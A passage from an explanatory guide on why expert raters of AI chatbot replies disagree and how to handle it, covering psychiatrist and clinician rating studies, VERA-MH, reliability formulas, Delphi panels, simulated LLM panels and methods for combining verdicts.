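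The quality of the reply mattered somewhat more. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree about those in between. Part of this pattern is true by definition, since a reply that only half the physicians pass is a disputed one, but a weaker pattern remained after correcting for this. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) reports the same tendency among people rating automated explanations of computer programs. Three annotators differed by at least two points on 253 of 1,233 samples, mainly those of medium quality. A team that tests its criteria only on excellent and terrible replies will therefore overestimate how well its experts agree.

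No physician marked the same item twice in the HealthBench data, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical, a borderline diagnosis, and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are as inconsistent when they mark chatbot replies, many of their disagreements are random.

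### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Interviews can reveal reasons for experts' judgments that their ratings alone do not show. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each. The psychiatrists practised using the scales and discussed them in a 90-minute session, then independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They did not know which model had written each reply.

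The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 over all the ratings, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits. The correlations may be low partly because the four models, all capable, wrote replies of similar quality. When there is little real difference to detect, the intraclass correlation is lower even if raters are careful.

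Psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving psychosis and suicide. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three ratings of a reply lay, on average, from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. The average was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic. They disagreed more about suicide, where a mistake could be fatal, than about ADHD, and the difference was statistically significant but only 0.14 of a point.

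In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and objected to replies that were safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C stressed culture and the user's circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know. A's ratings averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64.

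The disagreement over boundaries is the clearest case of a difference in principle. C gave a high rating for boundaries only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. A thought a reply only had to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. The psychiatrists' rankings of the replies still agreed a little, because the intraclass correlation was slightly positive. A steady gap between raters' scores is enough to make alpha negative, and C consistently applied a stricter test.

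The factor seems to combine two questions that are easy to answer separately. A and C would probably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. If these were separate criteria, there might be hardly any disputes over the verdicts. The psychiatrists would then have a much clearer disagreement about how many points each criterion deserves.

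The rest of the evidence for the three outlooks is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so it could be a personal habit rather than a school of thought. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings afterward, when they could have found principles to fit them. The account of C as strict throughout depends on which way the harm scales ran. Jafari and colleagues describe every scale as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, yet they take C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm factors to mean that C saw the most danger. If 5 was the best rating, those averages mean that C saw the least danger.

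Some of the disagreement came from missing information rather than principle. B remarked that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply and "might imagine a different person". A short description of the user might have reduced this disagreement. As with HealthBench, no rater rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was random.

### What more raters can fix

If disagreement is random, averaging several experts' ratings cancels much of it. The formula used above to check Amazon's figures, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts by how much. With three psychiatrists and a single-rater reliability of 0.269, it gives:

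(3 × 0.269) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 ÷ 1.538 = 0.525

This matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for the average of all three. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability. For 0.8, it is:

(0.8 × 0.731) ÷ (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9

A team would therefore need about 11 psychiatrists to rate every reply. For the boundaries factor alone, it would need 42.

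The same formula shows why readers should check whether a published figure describes one rater or a panel's average. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts' averaged ratings had reliabilities from 0.748, for instructions on how to take a medicine, to 0.940, for Western diagnoses. By the formula, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.37 for the instructions and 0.76 for the diagnoses. Experts can therefore agree well on some questions, but the single-expert figure for instructions is closer to the psychiatrists' 0.269 than to the panel's 0.748.

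Reliability figures for averaged ratings can also be too high if they are calculated for more raters than scored each output. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to judge 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. On four of five scales, reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single rater and 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. The averaged figures correspond to 15 raters per session, but only eight to ten experts rated each one. With nine raters, the figures would be 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn against treating the averaged figures as the reliability of the scores they used.

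The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against change. Its reliability was 0.03 for one expert and only 0.30 when the experts' ratings were averaged. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the experts had little to judge. Rewriting the clients to resist change would improve reliability more than recruiting more experts.

Averaging cannot resolve a difference of principle. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's view of boundaries and would give a typical reply 4, while the other half share C's and would give it 2. As the panel grows, the average approaches 3, a rating that nobody on it would give. If three-quarters of the recruits share C's view, the average approaches 2.5 instead. The average here mostly reflects who was recruited, whereas the formula treats the difference between A and C as noise around a true score.

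An average is still a reasonable summary if a team wants to know the profession's overall view. It is a poor way to decide whether the chatbot should have said that it was an AI, because A would pass the reply, C would fail it, and an average of 3 doesn't show which of them the developer has decided to follow.

### How VERA-MH's clinicians came to agree

VERA-MH, built by the mental-health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One language model plays the user, and another scores the conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot notices the risk and guides the user to human help. Clinicians also scored conversations to provide a standard for the judge model. Their agreement improved considerably between two versions.

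*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, in which 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each. Two clinicians rating the same conversation agreed 43% of the time overall, and between 36% and 48% depending on the dimension. The clinicians chose "best practice" for 46% of their ratings, "actively damaging" for 7%, and "missed opportunity" or "neutral", which counted as the same answer, for nearly all the rest. People choosing at random at those rates would agree about 40% to 44% of the time, so the early rubric seems to have produced hardly more agreement than guessing. Belli and colleagues blamed the low agreement on limited training and unclear differences between the options.

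Agreement was much higher in the second attempt. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 new conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the rating on each dimension. Of 1,350 comparisons between two clinicians, 1,121 (83%) matched.

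| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH, 2025 | VERA-MH, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3, chosen for varied backgrounds | 15 clinicians | 6 clinicians with one employer |
| Material | 360 single replies | 75 conversations | 90 conversations |
| Ratings | Eight five-point scales | Five dimensions, five options | Five dimensions, four options, decided by 30 items |
| Preparation | 90-minute session | Limited training | Training, practice and feedback during the study |
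| Matching pairs | – | 43% | 83% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | – | 0.77 |

Alpha is the fairer basis for comparing the psychiatrists with VERA-MH, because the psychiatrists' 0.269 is a different measure. The gap still has several possible explanations.

Experts disagree partly because of the form of the questions they are asked. It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. But yes-or-no questions don't ensure agreement. HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on broad criteria, and their rate of agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. Kappa was higher for narrower questions. It was 0.589 for the case-specific legal and financial criteria in *PRBench*, and averaged 0.61 between physicians who judged only whether answers were correct in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response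 Clinical Questions* (2026). These studies differ in many ways, but they suggest that agreement depends more on how narrow a question is than on how many answer options it has.

The material differed too. VERA-MH's clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, which reveal more about the user than the single message the psychiatrists saw. VERA-MH's simulated users ranged from no risk of suicide to immediate risk, and the ratings were spread over all four options, and this greater variety makes a high alpha easier to reach.

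The raters also differed between the two studies. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical approaches. The six VERA-MH raters all worked for Spring Health and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and shared rules for managing risk may have inflated the agreement. They also say that nobody knows whether clinicians elsewhere, without intensive training, would do as well.

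In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the improvement in clinicians' consistency to the rubric's format. The latest version has the judge model answer up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. This structure may well have helped, but the rubric, training, raters, conversations and answer options all changed between the two attempts, and the 2026 study had no group working without the questions. To separate the causes, researchers could randomly assign outside clinicians to the old rubric or the new one, and train half of each group.

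Clinicians still had serious disagreements when they answered specific items. In 27.5% of the mismatches, one clinician's answers led to "best practice" and another's to "high potential for harm", the best and worst ratings. This can happen because the most severe problem determines the rating for the whole dimension, so a different answer to a single item can move the rating between those extremes. Clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care.

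### Agreement by rule

VERA-MH's rubric also settles in advance the question that divided A and C. It rates a chatbot's failure to tell or remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". If the two psychiatrists had used it, both would have had to give that rating to any reply without a reminder, unless the reply did something worse. A would have marked down replies that seemed acceptable, and C might have thought the rating too lenient. Their ratings would have agreed almost perfectly without either of them changing their mind.

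This isn't dishonest, since someone has to decide what a chatbot should do, and people can criticize a written rule in a way they can't criticize an average. Spring Health invited public comments for 60 days, including from people with experience of suicidal thoughts, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled consensus on best practice. But the alpha of 0.77 then measures how consistently clinicians follow the rubric, not whether they or clinicians elsewhere would have chosen its rules. More generally, Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

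Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could have settled their psychiatrists' differences. They argue that someone would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that longer training might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. This is a good objection to presenting the result as a consensus, but not to adopting a rule. Doctors can follow a hospital protocol they would have written differently without pretending to agree with it.

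Leaving the question open doesn't keep the rubric neutral either. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that when a rubric doesn't specify a trade-off, judge models often apply their own without disclosing it. If a rubric requires both warmth and clear limits but doesn't specify which matters more, the judge model will prioritize one, and the psychiatrists may never learn which.

People who accept the same precise rule for combining judgements can still disagree about the judgements themselves. The same paper uses data in which four people compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers applied one fixed rule to these judgements, without a language model. When they replaced a person's judgements with those of one other rater, the rule's result differed from that person's overall preference about 29 percentage points more often. Two psychiatrists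 could therefore agree that harm outweighs warmth but disagree about which reply is harmful.

### Finding the source of a dispute

A team can usually narrow down the source of a dispute with a few quick checks. It should first show both pharmacists the disputed verdict and ask whether either made a slip. If neither did, each should say what she assumed about the patient and what she took the criterion to mean. The cause is probably missing information if their assumptions differ, or the criterion's wording if their readings differ. The team can then correct the problem and have both mark a new reply, since they may remember their answers to the old one.

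To estimate random inconsistency, each pharmacist should mark some replies again a few weeks later. If her new marks match her own earlier ones on 95% of those replies but match her colleague's on only 70%, random inconsistency cannot explain most of their disagreement. If they match her own on only 75%, the team should not treat the disagreement as evidence that the two pharmacists have fundamentally different views of what makes a good reply.

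It also helps to ask experts about their outlook before they begin, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, because explanations given beforehand cannot be excuses for particular ratings. The answers may still be incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. The model imitated seven of the nine less accurately when it was given their stated criteria as well as a description of their background. The model may have used the criteria badly, and the experts wrote them only after scoring. A team should still check what experts say about their outlook against their verdicts.

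Two pharmacists probably hold different standards if they disagree despite having the same facts, reading the criterion the same way, and each repeating their own verdicts a month later. Rewording the criterion further is then likely to hide the dispute. The team can put the question to a wider panel over several rounds, in case someone has an argument the others have not considered, and adopt an explicit rule for whatever the panel cannot resolve.

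## The Delphi method for pooling a panel's criteria

The Delphi method pools a panel's judgments without a meeting. Panel members answer the same questions separately over several rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers. The two pharmacists who disagree about whether a chatbot should suggest paracetamol could instead meet with seven colleagues and settle the matter in an afternoon, but the most senior person might speak first, and the most junior might keep a good objection to herself.

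### Origins at RAND

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to forecast political and technological change, including the effect of new technology on warfare. They named it after the ancient Greek oracle. The early work was classified. The first journal account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), described the aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

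*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists four features of the classical Delphi method. Anonymity lets panellists express an unpopular view, or change their minds without losing face. Repeated rounds, of which there are at least two, give them the chance to revise their answers. Controlled feedback means the organisers collect the answers and decide what to send back, so no panellist can dominate the exchange. A group statistic, such as the median or the percentage in favour, expresses the panel's opinion.

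Medicine has used the Delphi method more than any other field since the 1980s. Doctors use it to write clinical guidelines and to assess the quality of care, and both tasks resemble writing a rubric.

### From open lists to a final rubric

The organisers first choose the panel. One medical version uses 9 to 18 people with different expertise. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, thought that "extreme specialists" might not make the best panellists, so a panel for the warfarin rubric might include hospital and community pharmacists, a family doctor and a nurse from a warfarin clinic. Patients could join for the criteria about clarity. Khodyakov and colleagues advise members of the research team not to sit on the panel.

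In the open round, each panellist reads a few patients' messages and lists the criteria a good answer should meet. Panellists who have already talked through a real case with an interviewer will probably list more of them.

The organisers then merge the lists, which risks losing distinctions between criteria. "Warns about bleeding" and "states the bleeding risk" can safely become one criterion. "Says to ask a pharmacist" and "says to take no ibuprofen until a pharmacist has replied" should stay separate, because the second is stricter. The panel cannot vote on a distinction that the organisers have removed, so panellists should see which original entries each merged criterion replaces. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes using AI to support this synthesis and leaving the judgement to a small panel of senior experts. That would save time, but a model can also merge criteria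 that should stay separate.

Next, each panellist rates the importance of every criterion, for example from 1 to 9, and gives a reason. The organisers send each panellist a summary of the ratings and reasons, along with the panellist's own answers, and ask everyone to rate again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. This brings out the reasons for unusual views, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who hold them.

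The team should choose a stopping rule before it sees any ratings. It can fix the number of rounds or continue until the ratings barely change. Two or three rounds are usually enough, and each typically stays open for one to eight weeks. In longer processes, panellists drop out or give in to the majority just to finish.

The final report should give the distribution of ratings for every criterion, including rejected ones, and the minority's reasons. A variant called policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement among up to 50 people with opposing views. It would suit a question such as whether chatbots should recommend medicines at all, where a developer needs to hear both sides before adopting a rule.

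### How the threshold decides

Suppose the nine panellists rate the criterion "names a usual alternative, such as paracetamol" in both rounds, with the same wording each time. The team has decided to include a criterion if at least 70% of the panel rate it 7 or higher.

| Round | Ratings | 7 or higher | Median | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 7 | 3 to 8 | Excluded |
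| Two | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 | 7 to 8 | Included |

The median is 7 both times. If the team had instead required a median of at least 7, it would have included the criterion after the first round.

With nine people, each vote is worth 11 percentage points, so a 70% threshold means seven votes. A 75% threshold would give the same result, but an 80% threshold would exclude the criterion. Also requiring that fewer than 10% of the panel rate it from 1 to 3 would exclude it too, because the one remaining 3 comes from 11% of the panel.

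A team can't calculate which of these rules is correct. It can only choose one in advance, so that nobody picks a threshold to get a favoured result, and publish the ratings so that readers can apply a different rule. It should also treat criteria close to the threshold as unsettled.

The table doesn't show why the ratings rose, either. A panellist who moved from 3 to 7 may have read a colleague's warning that patients told only what to avoid may take aspirin instead, which also raises the risk of bleeding. Or she may have noticed that most of the panel disagreed with her.

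### Accuracy when there is an answer to check

Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. RAND, which invented Delphi, published the report, *Delphi Assessment*.

Later experiments were more favourable. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi panels with two simpler ways of pooling opinions: combining the answers of people who had no contact with each other, and holding an ordinary group discussion.

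| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first result is fairly convincing, because a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The advantage over a discussion is less certain, because a split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time under the same assumption. These counts also don't show how much more accurate the panels were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive. They think a well-run panel might do better than the experiments suggest.

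However, researchers can measure accuracy only if a question has a correct answer, such as whether a forecast event happened. No later event will show whether a chatbot should have suggested paracetamol, because that depends partly on how much responsibility a chatbot should take. The experiments therefore give only indirect support for using Delphi to choose criteria.

It helps to separate factual questions from the rest. Whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin is a matter of evidence, and Khodyakov and colleagues advise against Delphi where the evidence is strong. The team should send the panel a summary of the research and have it vote only on what the research leaves open. A vote of 78% then means that seven of these nine experts, having considered each other's reasons, think a good reply should meet the criterion. Their agreement gives the criterion some professional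 authority, as with a clinical guideline, but doesn't make it true.

### Persuasion or conformity

In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that opinions usually converged markedly from round to round. Convergence is welcome if panellists are learning from each other, but it can also come from pressure to agree, which anonymity does not remove. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that the majority view still influences panellists strongly, and that they may take a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Organisers sometimes give more weight to confident answers, but Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which this weighting made the results less accurate.

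People who change their opinions may not improve them. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested how group size and diversity of opinion affected people's forecasts. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them.

The best reply to this criticism is to organise feedback around arguments. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, did so with five professional software engineers and eight short pieces of Java code. In the first round, each engineer explained what every piece did, ranked all eight by how hard they were to understand and justified the order. The researchers then identified the pairs of pieces that engineers had ranked in opposite orders and, in the second round, showed the panel the anonymous arguments on both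 sides. The third round took place on an anonymous web forum, where a moderator kept the discussion going without commenting on the engineers' judgements.

The eight pieces form 28 pairs. Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings match, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| Round | All engineers agree | Some see a tie | Opposite orders | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
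| One | 13 | 2 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Two | 17 | 1 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Three | 21 | 3 | 4 | 0.93 |

Arvan and colleagues encouraged consensus but did not require it, and they stopped after three rounds, when the panel still disagreed about four pairs. They compared the panel's average ranking with 14 measures of how 44 students coped with the same code. The best match was with the students' response times on questions about what the code would output. This suggests that the engineers were judging something real. But with only eight items to rank, the best of 14 measures can match well by chance, and a match with the final ranking doesn't show that the discussion improved it. Showing that would require the first-round ranking to match the students' times less well than the final ranking did.

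A rubric panel has no response times to check against, but it can at least ask everyone who changes a rating which argument persuaded them. If most of them can't name one, the team should give more weight to the first-round ratings.

### Unlisted steps and missing panellists

The open round can also bring out tacit knowledge. In *‘Making the Implicit Explicit’*, de Waard, Wessels and colleagues (2026) asked South African obstetricians to agree on the steps of a caesarean section. The researchers started with 17 steps, such as the skin incision and delivery of the baby, and the panel suggested 51 more in the first round. Eight of these qualified as essential in the second round, although only three had come from more than one person. One of the eight was to plan how to enter the uterus before cutting it, which experts may do without thinking. If the researchers had asked the panel only to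 rate the original 17 steps, they would have missed all eight.

The final list had 28 essential steps and 38 "substeps", which either formed part of another step or applied only in certain circumstances. The panel rejected just two suggestions. A list of 66 items may be useful for teaching, but a panel writing a rubric would need to be more selective.

De Waard and colleagues invited 44 experts, of whom 28 completed the first round, 20 the second and 19 the third. In the first two rounds, panellists rated each step from 1 to 7, and a step counted as essential if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its average rating was above 6. The interval widens as fewer people answer, so dropout makes this rule for consensus harder to satisfy.

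The step of making sure that bleeding has stopped narrowly failed in the second round, with an average rating of 6.30 and an interval from 5.96 to 6.64. With 28 raters and the same average and spread, the lower end would have been about 6.02 and the step would have passed. In the third round, which used a simpler three-point scale, all 19 panellists rated it essential.

Dropout of this size is common, and Khodyakov and colleagues say it is not rare for half or more of a panel to leave. They recommend inviting extra people, keeping questionnaires short and sending reminders. They also suggest incentives, although only 8% of the studies in a 2021 review mentioned any. Comparing the first-round ratings of panelists who left and panelists who stayed would show whether one side of a dispute had dropped out.

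The choice of panellists can matter even more. Twelve of the 29 obstetricians who took part in at least one round worked at the same university, and the panel excluded midwives and private practitioners because these groups did not train doctors in the operation. Khodyakov and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that Delphi results depend on who takes part and are hard to repeat. Recruiting people with different backgrounds helps, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on who was invited. A second, independent panel would show this, and if it chose most of the same criteria, the team could be more confident that other experts would accept them.

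### Turning task analyses into statements

Delphi can also filter the results of cognitive task analysis. In *Development of the European Laparoscopic Intermediate Urological Skills LUSs2 Curriculum*, Carrion, Baekelandt and colleagues (2024) began with five difficult tasks in keyhole surgery, such as controlling a major bleed. Small groups of experts drafted a task analysis for each, a steering group revised the drafts, and the researchers turned the results into 275 statements. An average of 61 experts then rated the statements from 1 to 9. A statement passed if at least 70% rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 10% rated it 3 or lower.

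The panel accepted 205 statements in the first round and 28 in the second, and a final online meeting added two, for a total of 235 (85%). In the second round, 76% of the panel agreed that surgeons removing a whole kidney need a particular size of clip. That was enough agreement to pass, but the statement failed because too many (14%) disagreed.

Carrion and colleagues rewrote some of the failed statements between rounds, and the results show how a panel can arrive at a bland compromise.

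| First wording | Agreed | Second wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolar or bipolar laparoscopic scissors | 69% | Laparoscopic scissors | 80% |
| Vessel loops in two colours, for artery and vein | 60% | Vessel loops for artery and/or vein | 73% |
| 10 mm clips | 60% | 10 mm clips, when removing a whole kidney | 76% |
| 5 mm clips | 42% | 5 mm clips, when removing a whole kidney | 35% |

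Support for the scissors and vessel loops rose after the wording became less specific. The panel had also seen the first-round results by then, so the rewording may not be the only cause. A rubric can similarly lose useful detail if the panel settles on wording that nearly every pharmacist would accept, such as "gives appropriate advice about alternatives".

The clips suggest that a better remedy is to state when a criterion applies. Doing so increased agreement about the larger clips without making the statement vaguer. It didn't help with the smaller ones, presumably because the experts disagreed about the clips themselves.

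For one of the tasks, freeing the blood vessels of the kidney, the panel agreed almost unanimously on many points of technique, but all seven statements that went to the final meeting were about instruments, and none passed. Panels on AI outputs may similarly find it easier to agree on what a reply should achieve, such as offering some safe way to treat the pain, than on how it should do so.

### How OMNI's panel worked

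OMNI is a rubric for judging AI outputs in health care, including text, images and video. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, describe three rounds of review by 23 experts, among them doctors, pharmacists, psychologists and researchers. The process resembled a Delphi panel but lacked most of the usual safeguards.

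All 23 experts were investigators on the study. The team emailed them a draft with example AI outputs and a set of questions, and they replied with comments and tracked changes. The team revised the draft and sent it out again. In the third round, the experts also received an online survey asking whether the rubric was ready to test. The team had decided in advance to proceed if nobody raised a substantive objection, and none of the experts raised one. Cornelisse and colleagues don't mention anonymous answers or ratings of each item's importance.

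The panel considerably improved the draft, which had six broad headings, modelled on HealthBench, and a scale from −10 to +10. The final version has ten headings and four levels of agreement. Safety and completeness, for example, are now separate, so a reply can score well on one and badly on the other.

But the absence of objections is weak evidence of consensus. Cornelisse and colleagues concede that they may have mistaken silence or deference for agreement. A colleague who has no time to read the third draft raises no objections, and neither does one who approves of every line. A simple remedy is to ask each panellist to approve or reject each criterion, and to count missing answers separately.

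People can also agree on a rubric but apply it differently. Fifteen clinicians, again all study investigators, tested OMNI on 200 AI outputs and 50 doctors' replies from Reddit. All 15 considered the definitions appropriate, but across the four types of task, two clinicians chose the same answer only 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers grouped the answers by whether clinicians agreed that an output was good, disagreed, or thought the question did not apply, the range rose to 59% to 80%. Some headings are still very broad. "Safety" covers avoiding harm, arranging follow-up, referring the user to a person and, where necessary, disclosing that the content comes from an AI.

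### Panels of language models

A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the experts with language models. Each of five simulated panellists has a different persona, such as a malware specialist or an intelligence analyst. Each panellist makes an estimate and explains it, another model summarises the answers anonymously, and the panellists revise their estimates.

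Lorenz and Fritz tested the estimates on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. Each panel answered only once, so the test shows that the models estimate well but doesn't show whether Delphi rounds improve their estimates.

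They used two rounds when they repeated earlier human-expert studies. In one study, on the chance of successfully developing malware with AI help, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6.

The simulated panellists were less varied than their personas suggest. On questions about ransomware, two personas using the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. A "hospital pharmacist" and a "family doctor" played by one model may therefore provide little more than one opinion, and their agreement would be weak evidence that real pharmacists and doctors agree. Using several models would help somewhat.

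Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used a single model to simulate the whole panel in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*. They point out that simulated experts never drop out, and they expect little bandwagon effect because no panellist has a stronger personality than the others. Other evidence suggests that simulated groups agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In two matched comparisons, the model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right.

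Simulated panels are still useful for preparation. In the ransomware study, the instructions listed both the chance that a victim pays (30%) and the amount paid by those who do ($550,000). Most of the simulated panellists at first multiplied the two, although the question concerned only the amount. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning, and after they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median. A rubric team could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous criteria before sending them to busy pharmacists, or to collect objections for the human panel to consider.

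Simulated votes should not be used to choose the criteria. Lorenz and Fritz could trust their panels partly because they had checked them against known success rates, and no such check exists for whether a chatbot should suggest paracetamol. Newer models may make better estimates, but a human panel has authority because its practitioners are willing to endorse a standard and answer for it. If a language model cast the votes instead, it would set the standard for judging models like itself.

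## Combining verdicts and weights when experts still disagree

A panel can still disagree after its last round. Suppose three pharmacists score a reply to the patient on warfarin at 2, 7 and 8 out of ten, and none of them has a new argument to offer. A benchmark needs one result per reply, so the team has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that rule can decide whether the reply passes. With a pass mark of 6, the reply fails on its mean score of 5.7 but passes by a two-to-one majority.

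### Means, majorities and error rates

With a mean, a strong objection counts for more than a mild one. If the first pharmacist had given 5 instead of 2, the mean would have been 6.7 and the reply would have passed. Averaging makes sense only if a 2 means roughly the same thing to all three pharmacists. A majority vote doesn't require a common scale, but it gives a pharmacist who has spotted a fatal error the same single vote as a colleague who dislikes the tone.

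Majority votes work well when a question has a right answer and the experts' mistakes are unrelated. If three pharmacists are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Voting doesn't help if all three learned the same outdated rule.

Some raters are also more careful than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers, using patient records as their example. The calculation usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each reply as correct. It compares each rater's verdicts with the majority's to estimate how often she wrongly marks a criterion as met and how often she wrongly marks it as not met. It then recalculates how likely each reply is to meet the criterion,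 giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose one pharmacist's estimated accuracy is 90%, two others' is 60%, and half of all replies meet the criterion. The first pharmacist marks a reply as met and the other two mark it as not met. The probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the reply meets the criterion, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it doesn't. The chance that the reply meets the criterion is therefore 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the combined verdict is "met" even though two of the three pharmacists disagreed.

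In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), this method recovered the true labels of 1,500 items six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. But the 12 simulated raters ranged from experts who were right up to 97% of the time to adversaries who were right as little as 35%. Qualified pharmacists probably differ much less in accuracy, so the method has less room to improve on majority voting.

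The larger problem is that the method assumes each item has one true answer. In the study of three psychiatrists, it would probably have treated the strictest psychiatrist's low ratings for boundaries as mistakes and given them little weight. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes the same conflict in training models to reproduce the spread of people's answers. The method works against that aim because it is designed to find a single true answer.

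It also assumes that the true answer falls into a category. If quality varies continuously, as the clarity of a reply presumably does, the categories are only an approximation. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to pool scores from judge models, proves that in this case the method may never become more accurate than the plain mean, no matter how many items it learns from. The method is best suited to narrow factual criteria, such as whether a reply mentions bleeding, when every rater has given many verdicts.

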